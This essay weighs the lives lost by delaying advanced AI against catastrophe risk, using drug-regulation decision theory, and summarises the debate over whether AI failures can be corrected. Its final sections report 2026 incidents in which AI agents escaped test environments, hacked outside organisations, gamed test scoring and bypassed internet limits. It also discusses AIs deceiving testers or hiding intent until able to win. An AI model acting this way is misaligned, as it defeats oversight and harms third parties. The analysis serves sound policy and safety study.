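There is now a good deal of evidence on the safety of driverless cars, most of it from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. The latest peer-reviewed study, Waymo's own *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes with police records of human crashes involving the same kinds of vehicle, on the same kinds of road, in the same places. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes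 with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval: 87 to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the study's eleven crash types. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in crashes with suspected serious injuries.

In September 2026 Waymo published newer figures, which no journal has reviewed, for 270 million miles of driving. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The second percentage is based on a small number of crashes. In the data to March 2026, Waymo had about 3 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance. Waymo acknowledges that no comparison between its cars and human drivers is perfect. Its figures leave out freeways, come from cities with hardly any snow, and are not adjusted for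 the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. Waymo also has to estimate how many human crashes are not reported to the police.

Even with a generous allowance for these problems, Waymo's cars are probably much safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate. They already pass the RAND model's 75% mark on injury crashes, so even a regulator who followed that stricter policy might have let them drive. The RAND model counted deaths, however, which are too rare in Waymo's data for a reliable comparison. The open question about driving is now how quickly the service can expand.

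Suppose driverless cars had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers and did 10% of American driving. With 35,200 road deaths a year, reaching that point a year late would mean roughly 2,800 more deaths, or 28,000 if the cars did all the driving. The present benefit is far smaller, because Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 200 million a year, while Americans drive trillions. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one crash with a serious injury or death every eight days.

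Even 28,000 lives a year is less than 0.05% of the world's deaths, so AI would have to prevent deaths in other countries or from other causes to reach the 1% case. These cars would also stay on the road during a slowdown in the large general-purpose models that worry people like Amodei.

### Breast screening and new drugs

AI already helps doctors read medical images. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that the strongest evidence for AI in such tasks comes from randomised trials in breast screening and colonoscopy. The best-known breast-screening trial is MASAI, in Sweden, where researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI sorted the scans into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

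*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. But finding more cancers does not necessarily save lives, since some would never have harmed the patient. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings because the earlier one missed them or they grew afterwards.

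*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI was not much worse than two radiologists. AI met that standard, but the difference in its favour could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, which is 700 fewer to 280 more per million women.

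A drug-lag count would have to estimate deaths from missed cancers, because Gommers and colleagues report cancers found and missed, not deaths. AI seems to make breast screening more efficient and probably somewhat better, but nobody can yet say how many women would die if the AI came a year late. The number could be close to zero in Sweden and larger in a country with too few radiologists, where the time saved might let them screen more women.

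AI-designed drugs are further from saving lives, though some have done well in trials. The most advanced results are for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In its main Phase 3 trials (the large final trials before a company applies for approval), about 30% of patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, according to Dermatology Times (2026). In June 2026 Takeda announced the result of a trial against Sotyktu, a rival pill already on the market. *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* (2026) reports complete clearance in more than 35% of patients, over two and a half times the rate with Sotyktu. The drug helps patients, but psoriasis rarely kills anyone, so delaying the drug would cause almost no deaths.

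Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, could save more lives because it treats a lung disease that is usually fatal. After encouraging results in a smaller trial, the company gave it to the first Phase 3 patient in September 2026. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that follows the field, notes that as of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

Some AI-designed drugs have also failed. DSP-1181, the first to enter human trials, did so in January 2020, and its developers dropped it two years later. The company Schrödinger stopped work on another in 2025 after the treatment killed two patients. IntuitionLabs cites a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1 trials, which mostly test safety, but only about 40% passed Phase 2, which begins to test whether a drug works. The Phase 2 rate is about the same as for other drugs. AI seems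 to be good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but there is little sign yet that it is better than other methods at picking the ones that work.

### The wait for clinical trials

These results are modest compared with what the heads of AI companies expect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He has personal reasons to feel the harm of waiting, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

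Henninger put the usual time from a drug's earliest development to the market at about twelve years, so a drug begun in 2026 would reach patients around 2038, after Amodei's ten years are over. AI could shorten the early stages, when chemists look for a molecule, but a trial still has to wait for patients to get better or worse. Showing that a drug prevents deaths over five years takes about five years, unless researchers accept an earlier sign of benefit instead. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on much faster trials, or on drugs so effective that short trials are enough.

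Bostrom, who hopes for even more from AI, accepts part of this point. He thinks AI just short of the most advanced kind is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then time to reach patients around the world. His model still has death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. That might be right if superintelligence can predict a drug's effects well enough to make trials unnecessary, but this is a strong assumption, and governments and patients would also have to believe the predictions.

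Long trials do not by themselves reduce the number of deaths that a delay of AI would cause. If every cure needs AI first and then ten years of trials, AI that arrives a year late still brings every cure a year late, and the resulting deaths occur ten years later. A shortage of trials, however, could reduce the number of deaths. If hospitals can test only so many drugs a year, and researchers already have more good candidates than hospitals can test, then drugs developed with better AI would have to wait for testing. A year's delay in AI might then postpone the cures by much less than a year.

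Faster trials are another way to save the same lives. If cures arrive ten years after the AI that finds them, cutting that wait to nine years brings the cures forward by as much as getting the AI a year sooner. Faster trials have their own risks, as Vioxx showed, but they do not require building a more powerful AI.

### Three lengths of delay

Delaying AI can mean holding back one model for a few weeks or months, slowing all the leading companies by a year or two, or banning further development indefinitely. The number of lives lost would be very different in each case.

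When a company holds back one model, doctors and scientists lose only the difference between that model and the best one they can already use. OpenAI, for example, paused training on its GPT-6 Astra model for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In the 10% case, a simple count gives about 240,000 deaths from that pause. That figure would be correct only if the pause delayed every later medical advance by two weeks, and Lifland's example of the six-week pause suggests that the actual delay could be much shorter.

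Short delays can add up if companies repeat them with every model. In November, Amodei's follow-up essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop still better ones. Anthropic would start with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Scientists could still use the new model for medical research during the wait, so the rule would lead to deaths only by delaying later models.

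Lifland estimates that if companies applied the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, AI able to do nearly all office work would arrive about four weeks later. With the longer wait, it would arrive three and a half to five months later. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. The table shows how many lives would be lost if the medical benefits of AI were delayed by the same amount and never caught up.

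| Delay in AI's benefits | AI prevents 1% of deaths | AI prevents 10% | AI prevents 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 days (one training run put off for six weeks) | 3,400–5,100 | 34,000–51,000 | 340,000–510,000 |
| 4 weeks (14-day wait for each model) | 48,000 | 480,000 | 4.8 million |
| 3.5–5 months (60–90-day wait for each model) | 180,000–260,000 | 1.8–2.6 million | 18–26 million |
| 1–2 years (Amodei's "extra year or two") | 0.6–1.2 million | 6.2–12.4 million | 62–124 million |

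The last row is the slowdown that Amodei called for in September. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer. He does not estimate how many people would die because of the delay, but his hopes for medicine imply that many would. If curing most major diseases prevented half of all deaths, each year of delay would lead to 31 million deaths. The number would be lower if AI can do much of the medical work before it becomes dangerous, because Amodei wants companies to keep training models, only more slowly.

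Some people want a much longer delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, propose an international ban with no end date, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop the car.

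An indefinite ban has no fixed *T* to put in the formula. In the 10% case, with benefits that grow evenly over ten years, a ban would lead to 34 million additional deaths in the first ten years after AI medicine would have begun, and 6.2 million in each later year until ordinary research found the same cures. The speed of medical progress without AI has little effect on the death toll of a one-year delay, but it could determine whether a ban leads to tens of millions of additional deaths or billions.

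The number of deaths also depends on who stops. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, the rivals may deliver the same cures almost as soon. Few people would then die because of the pause, but it would also do little to make AI safer.

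## How should the two errors be weighed when one may happen only once?

Drug trials customarily give a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that chance should be to minimize harm to patients. They got 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the usual figure, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, about half the usual figure.

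Bayesian decision analysis weighs a Type I error against a Type II error by how likely each is and how much harm it would do. The same reasoning can be tried on AI, but it is not obvious that the method still works, because an AI catastrophe would be a one-time error, with no later decision in which to do better.

### Choosing a standard of proof

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explained the calculation in a working paper of the same title. They imagine a drug that either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and they give the two possibilities even odds before the trial. Approving the useless drug harms each patient by an amount *c*₁, and rejecting the good one harms each patient by *c*₂. Leaving aside harm during the trial,

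expected harm = ½ × *N* × (*c*₁ × *α* + *c*₂ × *β*)

where *N* is the number of people with the disease, *α* is the chance that the useless drug passes, and *β* is the chance that the good drug fails.

The values of *c*₁ and *c*₂ come from American statistics on death and disability, which use a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the harmful effects of medical treatment 0.07. So rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, rejecting a good drug does slightly less harm than approving a useless one.

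The trial itself also does harm. If the drug is useless, the patients who take it suffer the side effects for nothing. If it works, everyone with the disease waits longer for it with each patient the company recruits. Montazerhodjat and Lo include this drug lag in their formula by assuming that each additional patient per group adds 0.004% of the harm of rejecting the drug outright, so a trial with 1,000 patients in each group does 4% of that harm.

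They then looked for the trial size and pass mark that minimized total harm. The table gives some of the working paper's results, which differ slightly from those published in 2019.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best false-approval rate | Chance that a good drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
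| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 98.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

The best trial for a deadly disease is smaller and easier to pass. In every row, a good drug is also much more likely to pass than in a conventional trial, which is usually designed to give it about an 80% chance.

These results follow from the rule that, after the trial, the regulator should approve the drug if the chance that it works, multiplied by *c*₂, is greater than the chance that it does not, multiplied by *c*₁. With the severities above, the regulator should approve a drug for pancreatic cancer if it has more than a 9% chance of working, but a drug for prostate cancer only if it has more than a 58% chance.

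The results also depend on the assumption that a drug has even odds of working before it is tested. If only one pancreatic cancer drug in five worked, the same formula would lower the best false-approval rate from about 28% to about 7%, which is still looser than the usual standard, but by much less.

In his FEE essay, Tabarrok praised the working paper and used it to argue that the FDA is far too conservative. Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures support him for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases they examined. For the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer and account for about three-quarters of all the cases, the best standard is stricter than the usual one. Montazerhodjat and Lo wrote that it is "uninformed and vacuous" to call the agency too cautious or too lax without specifying how much harm the disease does.

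The FDA has started to allow this kind of reasoning. Its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, covers trials that combine new data with earlier evidence. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek write in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* that the agency no longer insists on a fixed Type I error rate when a company uses substantial earlier evidence, which they call a major break from the past. A company may instead propose a standard that weighs the harm of each error. The guidance gives that option only one rather generic paragraph, as noted in the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

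### The break-even risk reduction for AI

With AI, the question is usually whether to launch now or wait until it is safer. To be worth its cost in lives, a delay must lower the chance of catastrophe by at least the break-even risk reduction:

break-even risk reduction = lives lost to the delay ÷ lives at stake

None of the writers discussed so far gives the break-even figure in this form, but it is the number of lives lost to delay divided by the number of people alive, about 8.2 billion. If a year's delay leads to 62 million deaths, the ceiling from the previous section, it must lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.76 percentage points to break even. A drop from 5% to 4.2%, for example, would justify the delay.

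| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62 million | 0.0076 points (1 in 13,000) |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.076 points (1 in 1,300) |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.38 points (1 in 260) |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.76 points (1 in 130) |

The 50% row roughly matches Amodei's hopes for medicine. In that row, a two-year delay passes the test if it reduces the risk by at least 0.76 percentage points. The delay he wants would easily pass if he is also right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

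The calculation depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, and people can disagree about that even if they agree on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% and a year of further research would leave it at 20%, people would die waiting and the risk would be no lower. If the chance is only 0.5% to begin with, a year's delay could not be worthwhile in the 100% case, because even removing the risk entirely would provide less than the 0.76-point reduction needed.

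A high risk does make the expected loss from waiting a little smaller. Someone who dies during the delay loses nothing from the delay if the AI would have killed them anyway. With a 20% chance of catastrophe at launch, the expected deaths from a year's delay in the 100% case fall from 62 million to about 50 million, and the break-even falls to about 0.6 points.

Under the same method, a quick release is often better for a product that can't kill everyone. In the example of driverless cars doing all American driving, a delay would lead to 28,000 deaths, so to justify it a regulator would have to expect it to prevent more than 28,000 deaths from defects in the cars. A delay is unlikely to prevent that many, since the operator would withdraw dangerous cars long before they killed so many people.

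### Counting life-years

Counting life-years instead of lives strengthens the case for delay, because a catastrophe would kill people of all ages, whereas disease mostly kills the old. With Mulligan's figures of 4 healthy years lost for each person AI would have saved and 19 for each person a catastrophe would kill, the break-even in the 10% case falls from 0.076 points to 0.016.

A supporter of speed could argue that the result reverses if AI could stop ageing. At the low death rate Bostrom assumes after AI succeeds, people would live about 1,400 more years on average, compared with about 40 now. On this argument, a year's delay takes 1,400 years from each of 62 million people, while a catastrophe takes only 40 years from each of 8.2 billion. To break even, the delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 26 percentage points, and few people would expect one year of safety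 research to achieve that much.

But that argument counts the two groups of victims differently. If the choice is between launching now and launching a year later, the people who die in a catastrophe now would also have had a chance at 1,400 years. Using 1,400 years for both groups brings the break-even back to 0.76 points. The 40-year figure is appropriate only if the alternative to launching is never having such AI.

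All these calculations leave out people not yet born. Whether their lives should count is a separate moral question, and counting them could make the break-even value much smaller.

### One decision instead of many

The FDA judges many drugs, so its average results will be close to what the probabilities predict. If a thousand useless drugs go through trials with a 2.5% false-approval rate, about 25 of them will pass. An agency that minimises expected harm can therefore expect to do less harm over the years than one that doesn't. This reasoning doesn't carry over to an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, because it can happen only once and there are no repeated outcomes to average. A 0.76% chance of it amounts to 62 million expected deaths, but the actual number would be either zero or the whole population.

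Still, people often make one-off decisions, and they are right to care about the probabilities. Bostrom's heart patient may have only one bypass operation. If one surgeon loses 2% of patients and another loses 10%, the patient should choose the first, even though a single operation can't show the difference between them.

That example shows that a smaller risk is better than a larger one, but not how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit. People are often more cautious than a simple average would suggest. As Bostrom observes, few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubled their remaining life and tails killed them at once, even though accepting and refusing give the same average years lived.

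Economists handle this by giving each additional year of life less weight than the one before, and maximising the expected value of the weighted total (expected utility). Bostrom uses a weighting from health economics under which doubling someone's remaining life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with those preferences would want roughly a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life before they risked losing it all. The method can therefore include a strong aversion to gambling with one's life.

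A theoretical argument also supports using expected utility for a choice made only once. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions must choose as if they were maximising expected utility. The proof does not assume that anyone repeats a gamble.

One of the conditions is open to dispute in this case. It implies that even the worst outcome is worth risking for an ordinary benefit if its probability is small enough. That seems right when the worst outcome is one person's death, since people accept a small risk of dying when they drive to the shops. But someone might insist that no number of cured patients could justify any chance of human extinction. This position does not clearly favour delay, because humanity might also go extinct without advanced AI, for example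 from an engineered pandemic. Anyone who gave absolute priority to preventing extinction would have to choose whichever option made it less likely, even if the difference was one in a billion and millions of people died as a result.

Another objection is that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone together, whereas ordinary causes of death kill people separately. For someone who cares only about their own survival, a 0.76% chance of dying is just as bad whether or not everyone else dies too. But most people care about more than their own survival. When someone dies of cancer, their children usually live on, and so do the places and projects they cared about.

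That is a good reason to treat extinction as worse than 8.2 billion separate deaths, and the calculation can include it. If extinction is ten times as bad as those deaths, the break-even is ten times smaller, or 0.076 percentage points for a year's delay in the 100% case. People will disagree about the multiplier, but a higher one strengthens the case for delay.

### Risks that add up

An AI catastrophe can happen only once, but companies can run the risk of one many times. If each launch of a new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the risk over 50 launches is

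1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

A government that considered each launch separately might find a 1% risk tolerable every time and never notice that it had accepted a 39% risk overall. Even at 0.1% per launch, the total risk is nearly 5%.

The launches might not be independent. Suppose every company uses the same safety method, and the 1% reflects doubt about whether it works. Either the method works and all 50 launches are safe, or it doesn't and the first launch ends in catastrophe. The total risk is then 1%, and a safe first launch removes the doubt. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and full independence, because each success is some evidence for the method, but a later model could be capable enough to defeat a method that worked on earlier ones.

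The worry about one-off decisions is weaker when there are many launches, because a government can choose one rule that covers them all. Suppose companies waited 14 days before each of 50 launches, and each wait reduced the risk from that launch from 1% to 0.9%. The total risk would fall from 39.5% to 36.4%, which is equivalent to saving about 257 million lives. If every wait postponed the medical benefits by the full 14 days, the rule would lead to about 12 million deaths in the 10% case and 119 million in the 100% case. The rule would be worthwhile in both cases, even though each wait reduces the risk only slightly.

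Ordinary deaths also add up, as Bostrom's surgery analogy is meant to show. With 40 years of life left on average, most people now alive would die during a fifty-year wait. His model spreads these deaths evenly, giving each person a one-in-forty chance of dying each year. That is more than three times the present death rate, which is low because much of the world's population is young. Using his rate would raise the break-even for a year's delay to 2.5 points in the 100% case. The present death rate is better for a delay of a year or two, while Bostrom's is more realistic for a delay of several decades.

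### Probabilities without a track record

The method requires probabilities, and regulators can learn a lot about them from how often earlier drugs of the same kind worked and how much harm their side effects did. Advanced AI hasn't existed before, so there is no similar record of how often it causes a catastrophe.

With no track record to draw on, estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Bostrom describes Yudkowsky and Soares as regarding disaster as almost certain, and his own tables cover risks from 1% to 99%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but its author calls any such estimate "necessarily very speculative". The disagreement about AI is much wider than the difference in the pancreatic cancer example, where changing the odds that a drug works from one in two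 to one in five cut the best false-approval rate by three-quarters.

The break-even is useful because people can apply it without knowing an exact probability. Gelman and colleagues suggest that companies bringing earlier evidence into a drug trial state their assumptions clearly and let readers see how much those assumptions affect the result. People weighing a delay to AI can do the same. Suppose someone thinks a year's delay would reduce the risk by between 0.1 and 5 points. In the 1% and 10% cases, the whole range is above the break-even, so they should favour the delay without settling on a number. In the 100% case, the range includes the break-even, so they would need to know more before deciding.

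Policymakers who refuse to give a probability still act as if they had assumed one. Montazerhodjat and Lo worked backwards from the customary 2.5% to find how severe a disease would have to be for that figure to be the best choice. The severity was 0.02 to 0.04, no worse than the mildest of the 25 diseases on their list. Similarly, a government that refuses to delay AI by a year in the 10% case is acting as if the delay would reduce the risk by less than 1 in 1,300.

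This reply's weak point is that nobody can reliably tell a reduction of 1 in 1,300 from one of 1 in 13,000. If AI would prevent only 1% of deaths, almost any story about how another year might help is enough to justify the delay, and people could tell the same story next year. Anyone who followed the method mechanically could end up waiting indefinitely based on guesses that nobody can check, so supporters of delay need some evidence that the time would be useful, such as a particular safety problem that researchers expect to solve.

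### Precaution and worst cases

Some people conclude that decisions should not depend on probabilities this doubtful. Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. One rule for deciding under uncertainty is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama administration, argues that this rule is usually a bad one for governments, because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is and can lead them to give up large benefits to avoid unlikely dangers. But he accepts that it can make sense when officials cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it does not mean giving up too much.

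AI seems to fit the first two conditions. The worst outcome of launching is that everyone dies. If waiting only slows medicine, the worst outcome of a year's delay is 62 million deaths, so delay is the maximin choice. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much AI would do for medicine. In the 100% case, a year of delay would kill about as many people as the Second World War, and it would be odd to call that acceptable. In the 1% case, a delay of a few weeks would kill tens of thousands of people, which is still serious but much easier to compare with other things governments do to prevent disasters.

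Sunstein is also one of the best-known critics of broader precautionary rules. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a rule against any action that might cause serious harm is incoherent, because doing nothing might cause serious harm as well. One of his examples is drug lag, where the rule forbids both approving a medicine and withholding it.

Maximin has the same problem with AI once we count more of the possible outcomes. During a delay, a war or an engineered pandemic could kill everyone, and Bostrom thinks advanced AI could help prevent both. A careless rival could also use the delay to build a dangerous system first. If these outcomes count, waiting and launching have the same worst outcome, and maximin can't choose between them.

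Another way to deal with uncertainty is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative. Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, uses maximum regret to judge rules for choosing medical treatments. The table applies the idea to a one-year delay of AI in the 100% case.

| What turns out to be true | Regret from launching now | Regret from waiting a year |
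|---|---|---|
| The AI is safe already | None | 62 million lives |
| The AI is dangerous, and a year's work would make it safe | 8.14 billion lives | None |
| The AI is safe, but the delay leads to a catastrophe | None | 8.2 billion lives |

If only the first two rows are possible, the largest regret is 62 million lives from waiting and 8.14 billion from launching, so the rule favours waiting. Adding the third row raises the largest regret from waiting to 8.2 billion, slightly more than that from launching, so the rule then favours launching. This would be true even if the third row were a thousand times less likely than the second.

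These rules still require at least rough judgements of probability, because someone has to decide which disasters are plausible enough to go on the list. Sunstein's limited kind of precaution is most convincing when launching could plausibly lead to catastrophe and waiting could not. A delay of a few months comes closer to meeting that condition than an indefinite ban does, because it leaves less time for a war or a careless rival to cause a catastrophe.

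## Can an AI catastrophe or a delay be undone?

If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to withdraw it, as Merck withdrew Vioxx. But a failure of advanced AI might be more like a bad drug, doing serious but limited harm until people noticed and stopped it. Delay isn't fully reversible either, because lifting a pause wouldn't bring back the people who died during it.

### The argument that the first attempt must succeed

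In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case that an AI catastrophe could not be undone. Their subject is alignment, which the book's companion website describes as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe (*Resources for Chapter 10*). They divide the future at the point where AI becomes able to defeat humanity. Until then, they argue, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After that, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their methods only before this point, and the methods must then work "on the first try" (quoted in Adler's review of the book).

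An online supplement to the book, quoted by a commenter in the discussion of *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why earlier tests might mislead. Suppose people are considering making their co-worker Bob dictator of their country, and they first make him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well there only because the townspeople are watching and can still remove him. The trial can't show whether he would order the army to intimidate parliament, because he has never had the chance.

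Researchers could try to fool an AI into thinking it has a real chance to take over, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether the fake chance affects it as a real one would, and nobody could test that theory before relying on it. The AI might also change a great deal as it became more capable, or build successors that worked differently. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right the first time, as with some space probes, but those engineers understood their machines far better than anyone understands AI.

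The difficulty remains even if AI progresses gradually, because some system will be the first that could win against humanity, and people will have tested their safety methods only on weaker systems.

This shows that one step will be untested, but not how likely it is to fail. A participant in the *Non-Review* discussion observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tried it there. Safety methods might carry over just as well, or they might fail because the AI behaves differently once it can win. A Lawfare reviewer calls the book's thesis unproven for similar reasons, saying it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system.

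### The argument that people will correct harms as they appear

The main opposing view comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread through the economy in stages, as earlier technologies did. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects its effects to unfold over decades. An organisation would try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a dangerous system would usually fail while the stakes were low.

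Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would then shut it down and have it redesigned, so it would never get to run a factory, let alone take over the world to make paperclips.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about where to put the safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares ask how to make an enormously powerful AI want the right things, while Narayanan and Kapoor would try to stop it from becoming that powerful. They would give it access only to what its task requires, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that halt it automatically when something goes wrong. Some AI systems already deceive the people testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem, which researchers can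 work on by examining the inside of a model and using other AI systems to help catch it lying.

An alignment researcher in the *Non-Review* discussion gives a version of the argument that allows for AI becoming powerful enough to cause extinction. It imagines many AIs called Bob. One does an intern's work, a later one manages a team, and others might run a town and then a province before anyone considers making one a dictator. To take everyone by surprise, each Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at its other tasks. The researcher thinks this is very unlikely, and that if disaster does come, people will have missed many chances to prevent it.

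Other participants reply that an AI with hostile aims would have a good reason to wait until it could win. Good behaviour so far may show only that it was too weak to do anything else. People could also fix all the hostile behaviour they see and still miss some. But an AI with only a 10% chance of winning might try anyway if it expected a stronger AI to replace it, and a failed attempt would give people a warning.

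The two sides therefore disagree about whether the behaviour that would make a powerful AI dangerous will appear first in weaker ones, clearly enough for people to recognise it and fix the cause. This is partly a factual question, and events in 2026 provided some evidence.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. In August, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anthropic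 disclosed at the end of July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

In both cases people discovered the errors and could still respond. OpenAI contained its agents and later paused some training. The agents had not hidden their activity very well, since METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because their argument relies heavily on defences outside the AI company.

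But the attack also exposed a gap in their argument. The paperclip robot fails early because its owner tries it on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. OpenAI's agents were still being tested, and nobody had trusted them with any work outside the test. A system that can escape its test can do harm before any organisation adopts it.

The response was also slow compared with the attack, which ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI worked out who had done it. That was soon enough in this case, but it would have been too late if the agents had been able to do irreparable damage in three days.

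The repairs didn't last long either. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a limit on its internet access. The company stopped the run and, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, paused other training and testing of its most capable models. The incident was much smaller than July's and OpenAI reacted faster, but it fits a complaint in the *Non-Review* discussion that companies patch individual failures without addressing the underlying problem.

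These incidents are much weaker evidence of how likely an unrecoverable failure is. METR concluded that the agents in July were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, so the attack was not a small-scale attempt to take over the world. People might learn to prevent that kind of cheating without learning much about an AI that seeks power.

Counting incidents doesn't help much either. If each of ten incidents had a 5% chance of being unrecoverable, people would still have about a 60% chance of containing all ten. Even if the risk were 20% each time, they would contain all ten about one time in nine. A good record is also weak evidence about a much more capable model.

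Road safety researchers can use minor crashes to estimate deaths because they have records of both and know roughly how many minor crashes there are for each fatal one. Nobody knows that ratio for AI, and nobody could learn it from experience, because an unrecoverable failure could happen only once. The incidents make it more believable that people will get warnings, but they do not rule out an error that people cannot correct.

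### The ways a pause could do lasting harm

If AI would prevent 10% of deaths, each day of delay would result in about 17,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. Those deaths would be as final as deaths in a catastrophe, but a government that finds after six months that a pause is doing no good can end it and stop the loss from growing. This assumes that the government will still be willing and able to end the pause, and that the world will be no more dangerous when it does.

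Bostrom questions both assumptions. He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but offers no evidence for them, so each has to be checked against other cases.

One fear is that a temporary pause would become a permanent ban. Bostrom compares deciding to launch with getting into cold water, where a swimmer who fully intends to go in keeps finding reasons to wait another minute. The people in charge may also be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, and by then others with their own reasons for delay will have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries more about cases where a single dominant power or an international body controls the timing.

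The history of nuclear power is some evidence for this fear. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a public backlash over safety is generally thought to have severely limited nuclear power in many countries. But people turned against it because they feared accidents, and a serious AI accident could turn them against AI. A short delay that prevented such an accident might therefore make a permanent ban less likely.

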